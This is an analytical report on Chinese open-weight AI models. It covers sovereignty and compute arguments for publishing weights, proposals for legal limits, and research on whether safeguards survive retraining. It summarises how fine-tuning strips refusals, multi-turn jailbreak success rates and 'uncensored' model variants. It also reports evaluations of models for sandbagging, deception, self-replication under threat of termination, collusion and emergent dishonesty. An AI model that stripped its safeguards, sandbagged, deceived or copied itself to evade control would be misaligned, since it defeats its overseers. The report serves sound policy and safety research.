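According to the sovereignty argument, users who depend on a foreign closed model send their data abroad, rely on a system their own government cannot oversee, and can be cut off by the provider. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whose article Cheung and Wang summarise, observe that a closed Chinese model would solve the data and oversight problems, but its provider could still end the service. The argument concludes that Chinese developers should publish their models' weights, because only users who hold the weights are safe from being cut off. At a roundtable in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University similarly described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

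These premises do not quite support the conclusion. A ministry or bank needs its own copy of the weights, but a developer could supply that copy under contract without releasing the weights to the public.

The argument applies better to users abroad, who may not trust a Chinese company or its government to honour a contract. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan University, in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (2026), favour combining open source with local deployment to help countries in the Global South develop their own AI. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, replies that free weights can create a new dependency if a Chinese company then sells the cloud services and other products used with them. Zhang Huibin expects and welcomes something similar, writing that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the accompanying technical standards and governance norms.

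Scarce computing power gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights, because other companies can then supply some of the hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. In 2025, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI and their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion, according to Cheung and Wang. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model on their own machines.

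Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei describe publishing weights as a way to offset the American blockade on computing power. They also see a legal advantage, because American law treats weights uploaded to a site such as Hugging Face as already published, and the US government cannot easily stop them from spreading. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds two motives, prestige and a wish to undercut the revenue of American laboratories.

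These points cover what China would lose by restricting publication, but not whether publication is safe. A company could get much of the extra computing power by licensing its weights to selected hosts, though it would lose some publicity and the free improvements that outsiders make to a public model.

### Who could use the largest models to do harm

A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a more direct argument that publishing weights is safe. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run China's most advanced models on a scale that would threaten the country's national security, and that the United States has the computing power but already has stronger models.

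Graham Webster of Stanford University points out in Tech Policy Press that when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found serious software vulnerabilities, it had expert security staff and enormous computing resources as well as a new model. An attacker who downloads a Chinese model gets only the model. Webster asks, without answering, whether any groups have the expertise, computers and motive to attack China and lack only a better open model.

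The engineer's argument covers only threats to China's national security. A criminal group can badly damage a hospital in another country without threatening any state. Attackers can also rent hardware instead of buying it, although the rental company might notice them. Sun Chenghao, in a collection from Tsinghua University, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), suggests requiring cloud companies to check the background of customers who train large models. If the safety of open release depends on the cost of hardware, such checks matter more than anything the developer does.

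### Learning from the leader's accidents

Several Chinese experts have pointed out to Webster that if AI systems produce extraordinary dangers, the Americans will probably encounter them first. Webster suggests that Chinese officials may believe this gives them time to react. Their reasoning would run roughly as follows:

1. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones.
2. If stronger models bring unexpected dangers, American companies will probably meet them first.
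3. Chinese officials will hear of the trouble before Chinese models reach the same level.
4. They can then block the next open releases, or require specific precautions.
5. China can therefore keep publishing for now.

Webster thinks this may be one reason why officials have not intervened. The argument is reasonable as long as the gap is wide enough for someone to notice an accident, understand it and act. In August 2026, Webster put the gap at roughly six months, which he called the Silicon Valley consensus. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* mentions estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from a model like Mythos. By Raschka's count of days between releases of equal strength, the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days. Two months is not long for an American company to discover and disclose a problem and for a Chinese ministry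 to decide what to do.

The policy researcher Mark Witzke told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that such models are too dangerous to release.

The argument has another weakness that would remain even if the gap stopped shrinking. American companies keep most of their best models closed, so their accidents reveal little about what happens when people remove the safeguards from a model of that strength and retrain it. Chinese developers publish the strongest open models. If open release has dangers of its own, they will probably first appear in a Chinese model, with no earlier American accident to learn from.

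### The case for limits

Chinese scholars were arguing for limits before R1. In *Holistic Alignment Based Technological Diffusion*, Gao and Zhang (2024) accept that openness has commercial benefits and appeals to developers who want equal access to technology. But they worry about how fast society would have to adapt, and propose keeping some models closed to slow the technology's spread.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's institute, sets out the risks of open weights more fully in the Tsinghua collection. Xiao writes that the developer loses control of the model and that investigators will have difficulty establishing who was responsible for misuse. Dangerous abilities may also spread before anyone has assessed them or written rules for them. Since nobody can recall published weights, testing has to come before release, and some models should stay unpublished.

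Xiao cites a RAND Corporation experiment in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This is evidence that models can help with dangerous biology, but weaker evidence against open weights, because two of the three models were closed. But the makers of those two could still tighten their filters afterwards, whereas Meta could do nothing about copies of Llama 3.1 that people had already downloaded.

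A further argument for limits is that once someone shares an altered copy of a model, anyone can use it. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Altered models are therefore easy to find, but these counts don't measure how much harm they cause. Many people presumably want a model without refusals because they write fiction or find refusals irritating.

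Chinese regulators have some power over the platforms that host such models. China Policy notes that recurring enforcement campaigns now extend to open-source communities, and hosts can face penalties for failing to verify users or remove problem models promptly. But ModelScope, the main Chinese platform, holds about 170,000 models, while the American site Hugging Face holds more than 2 million.

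Xiao would have developers decide which abilities they can safely make public, rather than have China abandon open weights. Closed models concentrate power in a few companies, and people can misuse them too. A company could publish a model with general reasoning and coding skills, but would restrict one that had demonstrated chemical, biological or nuclear weapons capabilities, or advanced deception. Before releasing any weights, the company would test what non-specialists could do with the model and bring in outside experts. It could then release the model in stages, starting with researchers, and delay publication while safety research caught up.

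Other contributors to the collection want governments to act. Lu Chuanying proposes an international convention, modelled on the Montreal Protocol that protects the ozone layer, to set minimum standards for security reviews of open-source models. Sun Chenghao wants states to make sure their open-source companies keep supervising models after release. Companies can watch for reports of abuse and warn people about them, but they cannot supervise someone running a private copy, so duties that start after release can do much less than earlier ones.

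### What Chinese legal scholars propose

Several Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules based on these arguments. Among the earliest was Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose *Legal Governance of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recommends supporting open source, assigning clear duties to manage risk, and drawing up a negative list. In Chinese regulation, a negative list restricts the listed activities and permits all others. Zhou also led the drafting of a Model Law on AI, an academic proposal with no official standing. Its second version added detail on open source in April 2024 (Global Times, *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection*, 2024). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* keeps the negative list and adds a system of licences and registration based on it.

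Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law has worked on a rival draft. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang and Yang, specifies when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful before publishing, but a court can act only after the harm has happened, and may struggle to trace the harm to a particular model. According to Cheung and Wang, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and Zhang Huibin all favour matching the strictness of regulation to the level of risk. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei are the most enthusiastic about publishing weights. In their article, they want China to turn open weights into widely available infrastructure, supported by legal rules and community governance.

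Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed specific tiers at the May 2026 roundtable, which the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court had convened:

- For basic and general-purpose technology, developers would file with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

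Huang Li goes further in research supported by the National Social Science Fund. Huang would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that people could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

Chen and Huang would treat a strong coding model that also finds software vulnerabilities, such as Z.ai's GLM 5.2, quite differently. Under Chen's scheme, it would probably count as frontier technology, and Z.ai could publish it if it passed the assessment. Huang's rule, read literally, would forbid publishing it, and probably most of the leading Chinese open models as well. A workable version of the rule would need a threshold, such as the ability to find serious flaws that existing tools miss. Chen's tiers rely on words such as "strategic" and "core", which describe how important a technology is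 to the state, so officials could use them to withhold technology that is valuable but harmless.

Chinese scholars had already proposed limits before R1, in Zhou's negative list and Gao and Zhang's case for partial closure. The proposals of 2026 are more specific about weights and dangerous abilities. The open releases may have contributed to this, but better models of any kind could have had the same effect.

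None of the proposals has an obvious route into law. Zhang Linghan noted in a May 2025 article, quoted by Geopolitechs, that the State Council's legislative plan for that year left out the draft AI law that the 2023 and 2024 plans had listed. Ministries can still use the scholars' proposals when they write narrower rules.

### Two readings of Beijing's position

In August 2026 two analyses, published four days apart, drew different conclusions about where government policy was heading. Cheung and Wang wrote on 13 August that Beijing was converging on tiered governance. They expected it to leave basic models unrestricted, review the security of frontier models and confine the most sensitive ones to domestic use. They based this on the scholars' proposals, the Ministry of Commerce meetings, and an explanation of the tiers in late July by the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian. They acknowledged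 that scholars and official media were still only discussing the system, so "converging" somewhat overstates how settled it was.

Webster wrote on 17 August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In his view, Xi expressed both aims in his July speech without choosing between them. The government had the power to stop companies from publishing weights. Since it had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, officials evidently did not consider their risks unacceptable.

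Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because China already monitors its internet closely enough to trace anyone trying to mobilise people with a private model. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests or a demonstration that a model helps create a dangerous pathogen could change it. Even then, officials might let publication continue but ask developers to remove hazardous knowledge from the training data or strengthen refusals.

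In practice, the two readings differ mainly on whether a strong model will have to pass a security review before publication. So far, events support Webster's reading. DeepSeek and Alibaba both released major models on the day Cheung and Wang's article appeared, as Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. The October export draft sorted models by scale and capability, which looks like tiered governance, but it offered an automatic licence to companies that publish the weights. Its outright ban on models trained on core data resembles Chen's top tier, but is based on secrecy rather than the model's capabilities. In November, after registration had become compulsory, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

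The best evidence for Cheung and Wang's reading is DeepSeek's policy of 3 December, which allows it to publish its most capable models only with a documented safety margin. This is close to the review they expected the state to impose. However, DeepSeek will judge its own models under the policy, and no Chinese rule yet requires its competitors to do the same.

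## Experiments on whether safeguards survive publication

DeepSeek has promised to publish its most capable models only with a documented safety margin, but it is not obvious how to measure one. Experiments in several countries suggest that a model's refusals are a poor basis for such a margin, because a determined user can usually train them away. Most methods for making refusals last have failed once outside researchers attacked them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, though the best results come from small models and cover only biology.

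### What a test of the released model misses

The number of dangerous questions a newly published model answers in a test is only a lower bound on what its weights can do. If it answers three of 100 questions about biological weapons, a user can get at least that much from it. The 97 refusals are little evidence of what the model could answer, and someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing or teach it more.

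OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how loose that bound can be. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. A copy that OpenAI had retrained beat human experts' score of about 20%.

In worst-case testing, a developer attacks its own model before release, using as much skill and money as it thinks a real attacker might have. The result is another lower bound, since somebody else might do better. But if the developer has better staff, data and hardware than any likely attacker, it can treat the result as a rough upper bound. That assumption is weaker for published weights, because attackers can keep the file for years while retraining methods improve.

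Concordia AI turned off a hosted service's filters in its shutdown test of a DeepSeek model. Doing so is a useful step towards testing whether safeguards survive publication, but it leaves the model's trained-in refusals in place.

### Early results from China and elsewhere

Chinese researchers were studying whether safeguards survive publication before DeepSeek released R1. Yi and colleagues presented one such study at ACL 2024, a leading computational linguistics conference. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) summarises the study as showing that fine-tuning on a few malicious examples can easily subvert a safety-trained model. A 2023 paper had found much the same. Eleven months before R1, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory concluded in *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) that open access to language models needed reassessing, even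 for models with safety training.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the weakness. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer, where it starts either to refuse or to help, so an attacker has little to undo. The researchers found that extending the training deeper into the answer often made models more resistant to common attacks.

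These findings have since reached a Chinese developer's guidance on releases. In the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues warn that even well-meaning customers may weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. They thank Jingwei Yi, presumably the lead author of the ACL study, for comments, which connects the earlier experiments with the guidance but doesn't prove that Yi changed anything in the text.

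### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI published the most detailed worst-case test of an open model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The test assumed an attacker with technical expertise, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but could not build one from scratch.

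The team first made a copy of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also tested three open models, all Chinese: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

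| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in written protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting real experiments | Lower | Higher |

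*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, apparently even before any modification, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on tacit knowledge, and the DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimate for human experts.

In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. In most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues describe, the model managed its time badly or dropped promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with security.

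OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models, and released it. The team retrained only its own model, so the comparison is uneven. Retrained versions of the Chinese models might have scored higher, which would strengthen OpenAI's case but also mean that three widely used Chinese models were more dangerous than anyone had measured. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate those models' worst-case abilities. They also share the worry of Özcan and colleagues about a baseline that rises with every release. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss relied partly on Chinese models that were already public.

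METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was satisfied on five of its six urgent points. The sixth concerned the threshold for "High" biological risk. OpenAI told METR that it had set the scores for this threshold in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3, but can't tell how far it was from the threshold.

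The threat model also left out attackers who start from a version that someone else, such as a biology start-up, has retrained heavily for legitimate work and then published. This case seems quite likely for open weights.

The scores are out of date. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach the "High" level if progress continued, and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 has since come close to Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. A poor cybersecurity score from August 2025 is no reassurance about a model like GLM 5.2. Developers can still reuse the method if they repeat it for each new model.

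### Why larger models have more to lose

A developer that tests only the released version may miss how much more dangerous its larger models are. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two rates:

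- accuracy, the share of technical questions on related but mostly harmless topics that the model gets right;
- compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that it tries to answer.

The safety gap is the difference between this product with the safeguards removed and with them intact.

In biology, accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% in the original models and as high as 95% in the altered ones. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, the smallest one's score (accuracy times compliance) would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest one's from 0.04 to 0.81. With their safeguards on, the two would look almost equally harmless. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

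The product is a rough estimate, since a model that answers harmless questions well may be worse at dangerous ones. The study also covered only two model families, and the models had fairly ordinary safeguards. Kimi K3 is about seven times the size of the largest model in the study, so the trend may not continue that far.

The study also suggests that a model's size seems to delay attackers more than it stops them, although a senior engineer at Z.ai has argued that few people have the hardware to misuse the biggest models. The toolkit could not handle the 405-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight high-end processors, but the researchers found another way to do it. They described the effort involved across all sizes as relatively small.

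### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Some attackers don't need to retrain a model because they can get its help with prompts alone. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products. The models included Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek v3.1 and Z.ai's GLM 4.5-Air. Attacks spread over a longer conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single requests. The highest success rate, about 93%, was against a model from the French company Mistral.

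Cisco's follow-up suggests that closed models can have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company tested 15 closed models from five American developers and found attack success rates between 7.9% and 88.3% in longer conversations. Some closed models were therefore nearly as easy to manipulate as the worst open one. The maker of a closed model, however, can still fix the weakness afterwards.

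Chang and colleagues tested the models as released, so their results are also lower bounds. A model that did well in the study might still lose its safeguards if someone retrained it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

It should be harder for an attacker to teach a model new information than to get it to reveal information it has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), at the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

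The filter worked in two stages. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier then decided which of them to drop. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the keywords flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about threat-related biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards that developers add after the main training. Harmless retraining quickly weakened one of the competing safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

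When the researchers gave the filtered models a text containing the answer, the models could still use it, which matters for models that search the web. A second safeguard helped here, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood the strongest attack.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. Once neither model refused requests, gpt-oss showed about as much biology knowledge as would be expected without the filtering. Removing half may have been too little. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and were trained on far less data than a leading commercial model, and a larger model may be able to combine the information a filter misses.

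Graham Webster suggested that Beijing might ask developers to remove hazardous knowledge from training data instead of stopping publication. The experiments suggest this is feasible for biology, but it looks much less promising for cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders need largely the same skills, and a company that filtered out those skills would have a worse coding model to sell. Chinese open models also seem to be closest to the frontier in this area.

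Filtering also has to happen early, so a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long, expensive training run. It then has to choose between retraining the model and publishing it anyway. Retraining would be especially hard for a Chinese company short of computing power.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. The many proposed methods include practising against simulated attacks and trying to make the model "unlearn" a subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and found that defences perform much worse when researchers other than their inventors test them. Papers proposing a defence often report that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attack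 the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps.

A defence can fail even if its inventors reported their results honestly. It may work well against the kind of attack it was trained on but fail against another, and small changes in an attacker's settings can matter a great deal. Defences that hold out longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, which is a serious drawback for a company competing on quality.

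Counting the retraining steps a defence withstands can also make it sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material might be the real obstacle, but nobody knows how large an obstacle it is. They conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the retraining burdensome.

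Developers have barely tried to make safeguards that survive publication. Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records no tamper-resistant safeguards for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 family or Meta's open models. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) puts the number of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face at about 7,000.

### Whether open weights need separate tests

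Researchers who want a separate standard for open weights argue roughly as follows:

1. An evaluation should measure the model that people will actually be able to use.
2. People who download a model can use any version that they are able to make from it.
3. The developer cannot withdraw the model if a more dangerous version appears later.
4. It should therefore test modified versions before publication, and stop at a lower level of danger than it would accept for a closed model.

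The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth is more open to objection because a thorough test is expensive and an attacker has more options than any tester can try. OpenAI used its best training methods and a large budget. A smaller company that copied the procedure with little money might get a low score because it attacked its own model badly. No standard yet exists for how hard a developer should try, and Casper and colleagues warn that developers could pass poor tests with superficial safeguards.

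Defenders of open release could reply that the marginal risk of releasing a model may be small even if it scores high after retraining, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. But to make that argument properly, a developer needs to run a worst-case test and, ideally, retrain the competing models too.

Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten leading open language models released in 2025, one from each of the most downloaded developers. Only OpenAI reported testing a modified version of its model before release. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the kinds of safety measures the reviewers looked for, and the Qwen3 report had a few sentences on filtering training data. The developers may have done more safety work than they reported. Google and Microsoft did not report tampering tests for their open models either, so the omission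 was not limited to Chinese developers.

A later review suggests that little had changed by spring 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family followed all four practices checked, and most followed none.

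This evidence comes from a small group of people. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote both reviews and *Deep Ignorance*, and commented on the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai. Others can check the counts fairly easily, but the same few people helped write the standard on which they are based.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run tests that the developer skipped. Researchers anywhere can retrain an open-weight Chinese model and measure the result, which they cannot do as freely with a closed model. Their findings come too late to prevent the tested model's release, but the developer could use them when deciding whether to publish the next one.

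## Risk tests run in China

Since mid-2025, Chinese evaluators have tested dozens of open-weight models for dangerous abilities. Two of these tests measured a DeepSeek model both with and without protective filters, which suits open release because users can run the model without them. Other tests have adapted less to open release. Most published results describe models as their developers released or served them, so they are weak evidence of what someone could do with a retrained copy.

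### Yellow lines and red lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published by Shanghai AI Laboratory in July, reports one of the broadest sets of results. The laboratory tested 18 models using a framework it had just written with Concordia AI. Thirteen were open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Testing stopped on 10 July, a day before Moonshot released Kimi K2.

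A red line in this scheme is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. To draw the lines, the evaluators consider where a model runs, where the threat comes from and which abilities would enable the harm. They then place the model in a zone:

- In the green zone, developers can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
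- In the yellow zone, they should strengthen its protections and control its deployment.
- In the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

The experiments included questions about dangerous subjects and practical tasks. In one task, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In another, it had to copy its own weights and software onto other machines without human help. The evaluators also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid further oversight.

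No model reached the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion, because they were good at changing opinions, and some reasoning models were yellow for deception or for copying themselves. All models were green for cyberattack. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and it wanted a more detailed study of the threats before making a firmer judgment.

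These zones are hard to apply to a model whose weights are already public, because its developer cannot control how downloaded copies are deployed or do the monitoring that even the green zone requires. For the 13 open models, a yellow rating was probably more useful as a reason for caution about the next release than as guidance for handling the model tested.

The laboratory also measured ordinary abilities. DeepSeek's updated R1 tied with OpenAI's o4-mini at 86.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but scored 50.3% to o4-mini's 61.2% on a test of agents. Cyberattack and self-replication depend more on agent skills than on mathematics, so the green ratings may partly reflect a weakness that developers were already trying to fix. Newer models also scored lower on safety than older ones for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion (several AI agents working together, for instance to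 commit fraud).

### The February 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the laboratory's report the following February, with new tests in five of the seven areas.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | New work in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | All models green | More complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone possible for most models | None |
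| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Models persuading other models |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty learned from flawed training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of termination |
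| Collusion | No zone given | None |

Liu and colleagues give four reasons for the update: the spread of open-weight models, more capable models, the spread of agents and better ways of assessing risk. On the first, they write that the interplay between open and closed models has "fundamentally altered the threat model", and cite an estimate that open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. This is unusually direct evidence that Chinese evaluators were responding to open releases, though most of the new tests seem to follow from the spread of agents.

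Open models made up a smaller share of the sample than before, at 7 of 13. Six of the seven came from Chinese companies, though none came from DeepSeek. The laboratory also added closed Chinese models, so it could test Alibaba's open Qwen3 alongside the company's closed Qwen3-Max, and ByteDance's open Seed model alongside its closed Doubao.

For cyberattacks, the laboratory distinguishes between a model that helps a human attacker and one that carries out an attack by itself. It used hacking puzzles to measure how well models could help. The models could quickly solve puzzles of low or medium difficulty, but they consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered from errors. To test attacks without human help, the laboratory used PACEbench, a set of simulated networks it had developed with two other Chinese institutions. According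 to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, none of the seven models in the original PACEbench study got past real defences such as web firewalls. Liu and colleagues added 17 scenarios, for a total of 32 environments.

Those findings have aged quickly, since the laboratory finished testing on 31 January 2026, before Chinese models as strong as GLM 5.2 appeared.

The new experiment on deception is the most relevant to open weights, because it covers what can happen when people train a model further. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour from a few flawed examples and then behaves badly in unrelated areas. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest on other subjects when only 1% to 5% of the data was contaminated. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on carelessly collected data could cause this by accident.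 However, the experiment does not deal with deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon would choose training data for that purpose and would probably not mind if the model also became dishonest.

Liu and colleagues also tested protections, some of which suit open release better than others. They trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62% without harming their general abilities. The published weights would include that protection, although further training by a downloader could undo it. Safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection when agents picked up unsafe habits or reused unsafe tools, and anyone who runs a private copy can delete them.

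Another method sets an attacking AI against a defending one so that the defender gets better at repairing software vulnerabilities. Because it doesn't require control of the attacker's model, it is useful against both open and closed models.

The missing biology tests are harder to explain, because biology and chemistry were where the laboratory had been least able to reach a conclusion in 2025, and it had asked for further work. The new overview table also omits the zone ratings that the 2025 table gave for each experiment, so readers cannot easily tell whether the newest open models have moved from green to yellow.

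### Attack code from open coding models

CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, ran a narrower set of tests only on open models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the results date from July 2025 and cover nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results that November.

The evaluators gave the models three types of task: writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code. Some tests checked for ordinary faults, such as code that does not work, and others for misuse, such as writing malware. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

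*AI Safety in China* reports that people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the output could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get round their safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

People who download a model can train away most of its refusals. If a model writes good code and CAICT rated it low risk because it reliably refused harmful requests, a little retraining might make it high risk.

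CAICT did not include closed models, so the results cannot show whether open coding models were easier to misuse. It also reported most results without naming the models. A hospital that wanted to avoid the two high-risk models could not have identified them, and outsiders could not check whether the developers later improved the models.

Other CAICT tests cover harms less related to frontier risk. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, 6% of R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new kind of "content security risk", a phrase that can include political speech. CAICT also found that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when evaluators tried to provoke it.

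In the November report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not cover biological or chemical weapons. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

The institute partly closed that gap on 10 February 2026 with version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a collection of tests it first launched in 2024. *AI Safety in China* describes a new frontier safety category that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added categories for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. These additions substantially change what it intends to test, though they would all apply equally to closed models.

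CAICT has been slower to test the new risks than to list them. Its published results narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices, which produced little harmful content but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. Companies register their products for testing and receive certificates afterwards, so a developer with a dangerous model has little reason to register.

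### What Concordia's risk index measures

In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform to track how risks change over time in models from 15 leading developers, including American ones. It covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia's evaluators give each model a capability score and a safety score, and use a risk index to compare models.

In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia reports that the highest risk index of any model rose within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattack and 17% for chemistry. These figures describe the riskiest model in each area, so the average model may have changed much less. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell in every area except loss of control.

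The top score on CyBench, the set of hacking puzzles that Shanghai AI Laboratory also used, rose from 25 to 40. In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding problems in laboratory procedures. Safeguards were often poor. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Concordia also tried 31 ways of getting round refusals, and only the Claude and GPT families, most of whose models are closed, consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them.

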